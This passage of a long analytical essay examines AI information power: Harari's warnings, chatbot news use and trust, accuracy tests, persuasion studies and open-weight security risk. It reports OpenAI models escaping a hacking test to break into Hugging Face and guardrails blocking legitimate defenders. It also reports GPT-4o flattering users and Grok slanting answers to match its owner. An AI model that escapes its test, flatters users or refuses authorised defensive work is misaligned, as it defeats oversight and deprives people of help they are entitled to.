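Harari uses the printing press to argue that concentration is not the only danger, and that letting everyone publish is therefore not a sufficient remedy. *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for witch-hunters, appeared in 1486, and Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres*, which put the Sun at the centre, in 1543. Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, highlights Harari's point that the manual was an international bestseller and far outsold Copernicus's book. Printers earned more from lurid tales of witchcraft than from astronomy.

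According to SuperSummary, Harari argues that science needed both the printing press and institutions such as the Royal Society in London, which valued scepticism and expected to find mistakes. He concludes that "in a completely free information fight, truth tends to lose" (quoted in Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*). Institutions that correct errors cost money, so a society has to decide to pay for them.

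Social media is his modern example. Companies gave their algorithms the goal of increasing engagement, and by experimenting on users, the algorithms learned that hatred, fear and greed keep people looking at the screen. Anyone could post, but the algorithms determined what millions of people saw.

This argument favours neither side in the dispute over open weights. For a system to correct itself, outsiders must be able to discover errors and someone must be able to fix them. Outsiders have more trouble discovering errors in closed models, while errors in open models are harder to fix. Both arrangements therefore need outside institutions, such as a court that can order a closed developer to make a change, or a hospital regulator that can ban a faulty open model from wards.

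### The paradox of trust

Harari asks people at companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu why they are in such a hurry. Some reply that they would like to slow down but cannot trust their competitors, and that the most ruthless developer would win. He then asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are building, and they say yes. He described these conversations in Tokyo in March 2025, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025).

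Harari finds this backwards. People have thousands of years of experience in building trust with one another, and we rely on strangers on the other side of the world for much of our food, clothing and medicine. Nobody has experience of superintelligent AI, let alone of millions of such systems dealing with one another. He would therefore rebuild trust between people first. In Tokyo he called distrust between humans a bigger crisis than AI, because it makes the AI revolution so dangerous.

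The developers he describes are not necessarily contradicting themselves, because a company can train, test and monitor its own AI but has no such control over the people who run its rivals. However, fear of rivals tempts a developer to neglect safety, so the more it distrusts them, the less reason it has to be confident in its own system. Harari is also summarising private conversations with people he does not name, so his account is weak evidence of how common the attitude is.

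He sees the same shift among the public, where people who believe that journalists, scientists and governments are lying to them still trust the algorithms that choose what they read. In Tokyo he also gave the example of people who reject the dollar in favour of bitcoin, and so trust an algorithm over a bank. The comparison is loose, because bitcoin runs on fixed rules that anyone can inspect, whereas nobody can predict an AI model's answers by reading its weights. Surveys of how much people trust chatbots are a better test of his claim.

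### What Harari said in 2026

Harari's warnings in 2026 were more about AI itself than about the people who own it. At Davos on 22 January, he compared AI systems to millions of immigrants who would arrive at the speed of light and take jobs. He still had monopoly in mind, as he expected these systems to be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He asked the leaders in the audience whether they would let AI systems become legal persons, able to own property, sue and run companies without human executives.

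Harari also told the story, part history and part myth, of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies. The mercenaries won, noticed how weak and divided the Britons were, and took the country. He said leaders understand that human mercenaries may rebel, but don't expect it of AI.

In an August interview with The Economist, which ИноСМИ published in Russian as *ИИ нас победит* (2026), Harari called trust the most important asset in the world, ahead of oil, money and chips. He had already described AI as a risk to trust, which he considered humanity's most valuable resource, in the IMF podcast *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* (2024). El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he expected AI to take over within ten years if development kept accelerating, and thought some critical thresholds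 might be passed by 2028. But he rejected the idea that a takeover was inevitable, and called it irresponsible for people as powerful as Elon Musk to say it was.

His main example in that interview was finance. Few people understand the bond market even now. If AI systems invent financial instruments too complicated for any human to follow, no adviser will be able to tell a president why the market has crashed. The government will have to do what the AI recommends without knowing why, and will be unable to recognise mistakes that it still has the legal power to correct.

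On 5 October he appeared in London with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the extract in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that humans were still in control and could stay in control. He wanted people to use existing AI systems in medicine and transport, and did not want to halt development. But he wanted companies to stop racing towards superintelligence, because he knew of no case in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one. His own story about the bomb is a partial counterexample, since ideologues with no grasp of physics controlled brilliant physicists. However, they used institutions and threats, which might not work on an AI.

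The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), dated 18 November, is a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. They discussed whether far greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. The magazine appears on a Microsoft website, so one of the largest AI companies published a prominent critic of the industry.

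These statements differ from what Harari wrote earlier. When he published *Homo Deus* in 2015, he thought such AI might be hundreds of years away. In 2018 he wrote that AI would probably always obey its human masters, and that this obedience was the reason to fear it. Since *Nexus* he has called AI an agent, meaning that it makes its own decisions, and by 2026 he expected AI systems to develop their own goals.

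That change makes his advice harder to follow. Dividing AI among many owners reduces the danger if AI always obeys, because the danger then comes from whoever gives the orders. This fits his 2018 advice to keep data from collecting in too few hands, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. But if AI might disobey, every extra developer of superintelligence adds risk, and someone must stop them all. An authority strong enough to do that would itself be a dangerous concentration of power unless courts, journalists and other governments could correct it.

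### Objections and replies

Publishers Weekly called *Nexus* "ambitious but muddled" in a review carried by Apple Books. Histories on this scale are commonly criticised for choosing only the examples that fit, and the printing press is a fair test of whether Harari does this. Sales are a poor measure of a technical book's influence. Copernicus wrote his book for astronomers, and the historian Owen Gingerich tracked down hundreds of early copies and found margins full of their notes. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print helped science directly, because scholars in different cities could compare identical texts and correct them in the next edition.

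Harari can accept all of this. He claims that the press was not enough and that science depended on correcting errors, which Eisenstein's scholars were doing. But her work suggests that wide distribution helps such practices develop, so openness deserves more credit than his example gives it.

China is a harder case for Harari. Its economy grew rapidly for decades under a single party, long before modern AI could have helped the centre process information. The best reply is that the party let markets and local governments make many economic decisions, as Hayek would have recommended. But if so, a country can disperse economic information while keeping political power concentrated, and Harari's two models are too simple to describe such a country.

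Other reviewers reject the idea that AI is an agent. barcelona.cat's *Nexus* (2025) accepts Harari's account of governments as information networks, but argues that AI remains a tool that depends on goals set by people. It adds that humanity has managed nuclear risks for nearly eight decades and should be able to manage AI. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, argues that AI only simulates thought.

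A system can make decisions that matter without thinking like a person. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant goes without the money whether or not the software understands the decision. Likewise, the OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face mattered whether or not the model understood what it was doing. If the critics are right that AI is only a tool, Harari's 2018 warning still applies in full, because a perfectly obedient tool gives its owner the most power.

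*The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4* agrees that self-correction is better than the alternative, but argues that Harari overestimates how quickly and how well it works. If the democracy in the earlier calculation had only a 5% chance each year of correcting a disastrous policy, it would spend 0.1/0.15, or 67%, of its time in error, and the uncorrectable AI would do better for the first 54 years. Harari's argument therefore depends on institutions that work reasonably fast. Court cases and election cycles take years, while AI companies release new models every few months.

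The same critic objects that Harari assumes there is a truth to be found. That assumption is reasonable for a drug's side effects or the strength of a bridge, but less reasonable for disputes about values, which a court or a newspaper may settle without correcting an error.

His remedies are often too general to act on. In 2018 he advised readers to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralised processing, but no legislature could pass that as a law. Some of his later proposals are more precise. He would protect people's freedom to post almost anything, but deny that right to bots and algorithms, and hold a company responsible when its software recommends hateful conspiracy theories to millions. A legislature could write that last rule, though someone would have to decide what counts as a conspiracy theory. The rule would be harder to apply to chatbots, because they give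 each user a different answer in private, and journalists and regulators don't see most of those answers.

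## Trust in AI as a source of information

Whether an AI company could gain an information monopoly depends on how many people use AI for information, how much they trust it, how often it is right and how easily the company can change its answers. A chatbot that few people trust would give the company little control, even if the company could change its answers at any time.

### How many people use it

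The Digital News Report 2026 is based on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Use of chatbots for news did not rise in Britain or the United States (Press Gazette, 2026).

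Americans also made limited use of AI for election information before the November 2026 midterms. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports an October survey of 5,273 adults. Its 8% figure may be lower because Pew did not count people who only planned to use AI.

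These surveys probably understate how much AI-generated text people read. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still see an AI summary above their search results. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of AI search results rose from 7% of Americans in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11%. Estimates vary a good deal between surveys, however, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put daily chatbot use at about a quarter of Americans.

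People also use chatbots to judge other sources. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. If that habit spreads, a few AI companies will influence which news sources people believe as well as what they read.

### How far people trust it

Trust in news from AI chatbots is low among the general public but much higher among people who use them for news. In the Reuters Institute survey, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who used chatbots for news and 17% among everyone else. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or use may build trust, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two.

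Americans are at least as doubtful. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults, found that 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI was reliable, while 49% had little or no confidence in it. Only 20% found such information easy to verify. People express more trust when asked about a narrower task. Just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

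The evidence here gives little support to Harari's claim that people who distrust journalists put their faith in algorithms. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. If distrust of the press were driving people to AI, the heaviest users should be people who have given up on the news. In the United States, strong trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% to 16% in two years, but strong confidence in AI is lower still. Most people who lose faith in one source seem to become wary of the others too.

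Asking a chatbot to assess a source is especially common in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. People there seem to be using AI to check a press they doubt. But these surveys compare countries and groups at a single point in time. Showing that distrust leads people to use AI would require following the same people for several years.

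AI's mistakes can also damage trust in the sources it cites. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A newspaper could therefore lose readers' trust over a chatbot's mistake, and those readers might then be less likely to believe the newspaper when it corrects the error.

### How accurate the answers are

Four large tests produced very different error rates. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade answers about the news. The other three tests concerned American elections. One was *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Greenwood (2026) gives the detailed ISD results in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections.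 The Results Are Mixed*. Another was a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which Gardner (2026) summarises in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The last was the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026).

| Test | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 2,709 answers about news from four free assistants, May and June 2025 | 45% had a significant problem of some kind, 20% a significant problem with accuracy |
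| ISD | 900 English answers to ordinary voting questions from six models | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, 6% inaccurate |
| Gardner | Sample of October 2026 answers on how to vote, from seven services | 13.9% inaccurate or outdated, 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| States United Democracy Center | ChatGPT and Google AI, second round, early 2026 | No verifiable factual errors, but many gaps |

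Much of the difference comes from what each test counted as a failure. The largest problem in the EBU study was sourcing. In 31% of answers, the assistant cited no source or made claims that the cited source did not support. When Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer used a satirical radio sketch as evidence and linked to an unrelated newspaper video. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants.

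The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they want AI companies to credit them and give their work more prominence. They also told the assistants to use their own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The models they tested are now well out of date, and the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests had already fallen from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. But the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first round.

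Chatbots differ widely in accuracy. On questions about how to vote, Gardner reports that Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit that ran the test said it had obtained comparable results on the web. Microsoft said in the same article that it had since improved Copilot's election answers. ISD also found that 64% of Claude's answers were complete and accurate, compared with 89% of ChatGPT's.

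The services also did worse in Spanish than in English. ISD found problems in 55% of Spanish answers, nearly twice the English rate. In Gardner's figures, the services gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

The models did better when ISD asked loaded questions, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. They rejected the false premise in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. A model can usually draw on many published corrections of a well-known myth, but a county's new registration deadline may appear on only one official page. Voters who ask routine questions may therefore be more likely to be misled.

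### How an owner can change the answers

Those errors are mostly accidents, but a developer can also change answers on purpose. One way is to select the training data. If the developer leaves out a banned newspaper and includes a lot of government news, the model will learn the government's vocabulary and version of events. This method is slow and its effects are hard to predict, because the developer has to retrain the model to see them.

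Developers can shape a model's answers more precisely through later tuning, in which people or another model rate sample answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that gave more weight to users' approval, and the model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI had not intended this and withdrew the update within days. But a developer could deliberately use the same procedure to make answers favourable to itself more common.

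The quickest method is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company's software places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Companies also choose which websites a chatbot searches. In October 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, AI services sharply reduced their use of social media as a source for election answers, according to Gardner. Campaign websites went from supplying slightly fewer citations than social media to supplying about two and a half times as many.

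A company that runs a closed model can change its answers for every user at once, because all users send their questions to copies of the same weights, under instructions that the company controls. A newspaper owner who wants to slant the news needs the cooperation of editors and reporters, some of whom may resign or talk to a rival. The developer of an open-weight model can't alter copies that people have already downloaded, although a company that hosts a copy can add its own instructions.

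A small change to a chatbot's instructions can distort its answers. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions early that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised tighter review and began publishing the instructions.

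In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. Later that week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do it. xAI said the model had been looking for the company's view so it could match it, and changed the instructions.

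In May and July the public noticed within hours, because Grok replies in public on X and the answers were grotesque. A careful owner would be harder to catch. If 1% of a chatbot's answers on some topic contained a planted falsehood, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the same audit might find nothing false if the answers misled by leaving out inconvenient facts or putting the owner's argument first.

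### What states add

Governments can influence a chatbot's answers without owning it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Baidu version associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms. *Propaganda is already influencing large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found text from China's state-coordinated media in widely used training data. It also found that commercial models gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. This could happen without the models' American developers intending it, because they train on public text, and a state changes what that text contains when it publishes large numbers of articles online and blocks its critics.

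China also regulates developers directly, requiring public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models were more restrictive even in English, where uncensored text is plentiful, so training data probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

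If a model's weights are open, outsiders can correct some of its censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and published the result. Only the developer can retrain and release a closed model in this way.

States can also publish material in the hope that chatbots will find it when they search. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) tested four chatbots and found a rate of 5%. It attributes most of the failures to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If so, publishing accurate information on those subjects is the easiest defence.

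### How far AI can change people's minds

Controlling what a chatbot says gives its owner political power only if the chatbot changes people's opinions. Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, tested whether chatbots do this.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants stated their preference on a 100-point scale, discussed the election with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and then stated their preference again. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing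 voters moved about 10 points. The effects were larger than those of video advertisements usually are, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points out of 100 compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

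Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point of persuasion. The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, and each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Instructing a model to focus on information, a change that a company can make to its standing instructions in an afternoon, raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. Accuracy more likely fell because models pushed to produce facts ran out of accurate ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that models also made more false claims when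 arguing for right-wing positions.

The largest developers have only a modest advantage in persuasion. Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while tuning a small open-weight model for persuasion raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Such a model can run on a laptop. Keeping frontier models closed would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI from political campaigns.

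Debating skill isn't enough for people to match AI at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had since received coaching. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver.

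Experiments like these show how AI can influence people who agree to a political conversation, but they do not show its effect in an ordinary campaign. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that real political settings may be different. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard, although being paid to listen may have had the opposite effect.

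A rough calculation shows how much an AI provider's influence on an election depends on use and market share. Suppose 10% of voters use AI to decide how to vote, as in the AP-NORC survey, half of them use the same provider, and its slant changes the votes of 4% of those people. The slant then changes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.2%, of all votes. Each switch moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the margin moves by 0.4 points, which would decide only a very close election. If 60% of voters relied on AI and one provider served 80% of them, the same slant would move the margin by 3.8 points, more than twice Trump's lead in the popular vote in 2024.

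### When persuasion corrects errors

The same ability can move people towards the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and remained lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

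Later experiments repeated the result and looked for its cause. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), the effect was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello's group found in other tests that facts and evidence produced most of the effect. The result therefore does not depend on special trust in AI. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford welcomes the persuasion studies because a voter who changes their mind after reading good evidence has not been manipulated.

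That defence holds only while the evidence is good. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief. The outcome therefore depends largely on the instructions, which the provider writes in ordinary use.

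### Can one chatbot check another?

Competition between AI providers protects users most when one provider slants its own product. The instruction that made Grok bring up South Africa in answers about baseball existed only at xAI, so ChatGPT and Gemini were unaffected. Anyone could have found the problem by asking another chatbot the same question, and could have switched to it.

Mistakes are harder to catch by asking a second model, because different companies' models often make the same ones. Suppose a voter asks both ChatGPT and Claude about a registration deadline, and that ChatGPT is wrong 10% of the time and Claude 33%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 3.3% of the time, so Claude would contradict about two-thirds of ChatGPT's mistakes. If Claude repeated every mistake ChatGPT made, both would be wrong 10% of the time, and asking Claude would catch none of those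 mistakes. Claude would also be wrong in another 23% of cases where ChatGPT was right, and the voter would have to work out which to believe.

Different AI models can give very similar answers to open questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that it is a weaver. Someone who consults three chatbots about a moral or political question may mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. Comparing chatbots would also fail to expose propaganda in their shared training data, because every model would have learned from it.

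If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, competition can also lead companies to offer a conservative one and a progressive one, and few users will consult the other for a second opinion. Trust in US government information already depends on party. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026 it rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

Checking the original source is a better test than asking another model. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people use chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story. That is nearly half of users, though people tend to exaggerate such habits. Those who click through are more likely than search engine users to say they want to verify the information.

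Chatbots' reliability as a source of information depends on news outlets continuing to publish original reporting. Local and regional outlets supplied 17% of the citations in Gardner's study, more than the national press. But readers who are satisfied with a chatbot's answer don't visit the newspaper, and the *Financial Times* has reported losing 25% to 30% of its traffic from search. If AI companies put local papers out of business, rival chatbots will have fewer independently reported facts to draw on, and propagandists will have more data voids to fill.

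The original source for voting information is usually a state election website. The States United Democracy Center found that chatbots did not consistently send voters there. In ISD's tests with loaded questions, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 directed users to reliable sources more than 90% of the time, compared with only about 40% for Meta's Muse Spark.

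## Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more

The danger of one company slanting millions of answers is a good reason to spread AI among many owners. The risk in spreading it depends on what criminals and terrorists could do with the same models, and on how much better their targets could defend themselves with them. The signatories of the July 2026 open-weights letter expect broad access to help defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers.

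### Marginal risk

If any library has a book that explains how a poison works, a chatbot that gives the same explanation adds very little danger. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other colleagues used this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) to build a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow.

Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. An analyst identifies a threat, then works out how much of that risk already exists and how well current defences handle it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to published research on misuse, from phishing emails to biological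 weapons, and found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Models were much weaker then than they are today, so the finding is more dated than the method.

Developers now use such comparisons to justify releases. Reflection AI released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026. It compared Beam in a small trial with Kimi K3, an open model that novices could already download. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial found no statistically significant difference between the two, but it involved no laboratory work.

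The comparison is fair for a single release, but every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive open models each add 10% to the existing risk, each developer can call its own contribution small, yet the total risk grows to 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

### Why attack may gain first and defence later

Marginal risk also depends on what defenders do with the new tool. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase can favour attack at first and defence later. For example, if a defender has too few soldiers to cover a long border, extra soldiers on both sides help the invader, who can send them all through one gap. Once the defender can cover the whole border, further increases help the defender.

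Software can follow the same pattern. Suppose attackers and defenders search the same program, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they alone find. For each flaw, the chance of that is

p × (1 − p)

The table also gives the chance that attackers end up with at least one usable flaw in a program that has 20.

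| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Only attackers find it | Attackers have at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 85% |
| 50% | 25% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 9% | 85% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |

Giving everyone better tools makes the program less safe at first, then safer. But if one flaw is enough to break in, defenders are no better off than at the start until they find more than 90% of the flaws.

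Both supporters and opponents of gatekeeping can use this model. Gatekeeping is meant to improve only the defenders' tools. If defenders find 50% of flaws while attackers still find 10%, the chance that only attackers find a given flaw is 5% (0.1 × 0.5), compared with 25% if both sides get the better tool. Supporters of open weights can reply that the two searches are not independent, because two sides using the same AI model will find many of the same flaws. Defenders who search first can then fix flaws that attackers would have used. This reply holds only if defenders do search first and fix what they find before anyone uses it.

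### What Mythos changed in software security

It is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separates the skill of finding a flaw in a program from the skill of exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Attackers need both skills, while defenders mostly need the first.

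Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws than earlier models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

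The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, its access programme, so much of the increase may have come from extra searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

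Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already run several AI scanners on the code. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.

Mythos's clearer improvement is in writing exploits, which only attackers need but which also help defenders by proving that a flaw is real. Defenders with Mythos spend less time on false alarms and can fix the most dangerous flaws first. The index gives little evidence of how much this helps them, because only one of its benchmarks tests defence specifically. Epoch AI concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

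### When the defenders' tools refuse to help

A capable model is no use to defenders if it won't help them. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into part of its systems.

Afterwards, the story spread that closed American models had failed the victim and an open Chinese model had helped. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reported that "American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code", and that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did the analysis.

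Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms most of this. Its staff had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but their requests were full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked them because the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

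Hugging Face did not name the models that failed or say they were American. Fortune (2026) reports that the team had tried an unnamed model from one of the leading US companies, which is plausible but does not come from Hugging Face's own post. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

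The London law firm Mishcon de Reya draws a stronger conclusion in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It points out that the intruder was a closed model whose developer had reduced its refusals for the test, while the victim had to use commercial models with their refusals in place. In this case the safeguards restricted the side that was following the rules. The firm adds that commercial models regularly refuse to help with authorised security testing, even when the tester has written permission.

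One incident cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from wider access in general. GLM-5.2 was useful because Hugging Face controlled it, and reading logs did not require the best model. A closed provider could have solved the same problem by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance. Hugging Face also has AI engineers and powerful computers, while a small hospital under attack might have neither.

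In June, after a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and its public model Fable 5, about 100 cybersecurity leaders wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", The Next Web reports. Their letter is evidence that defenders value access to the most capable AI, but it does not show that developers should publish the weights, because the models they wanted back were closed.

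Any safeguard that refuses requests will allow some harmful ones and block some harmless ones. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. A stricter filter would stop more attackers but also turn away more people like Hugging Face's investigators.

### Does AI help novices in biology?

Two controlled studies published in February 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI helps untrained people with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them at a computer. Both studies used the leading models of mid-2025.

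| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices |
| Tasks | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of written and programming tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |

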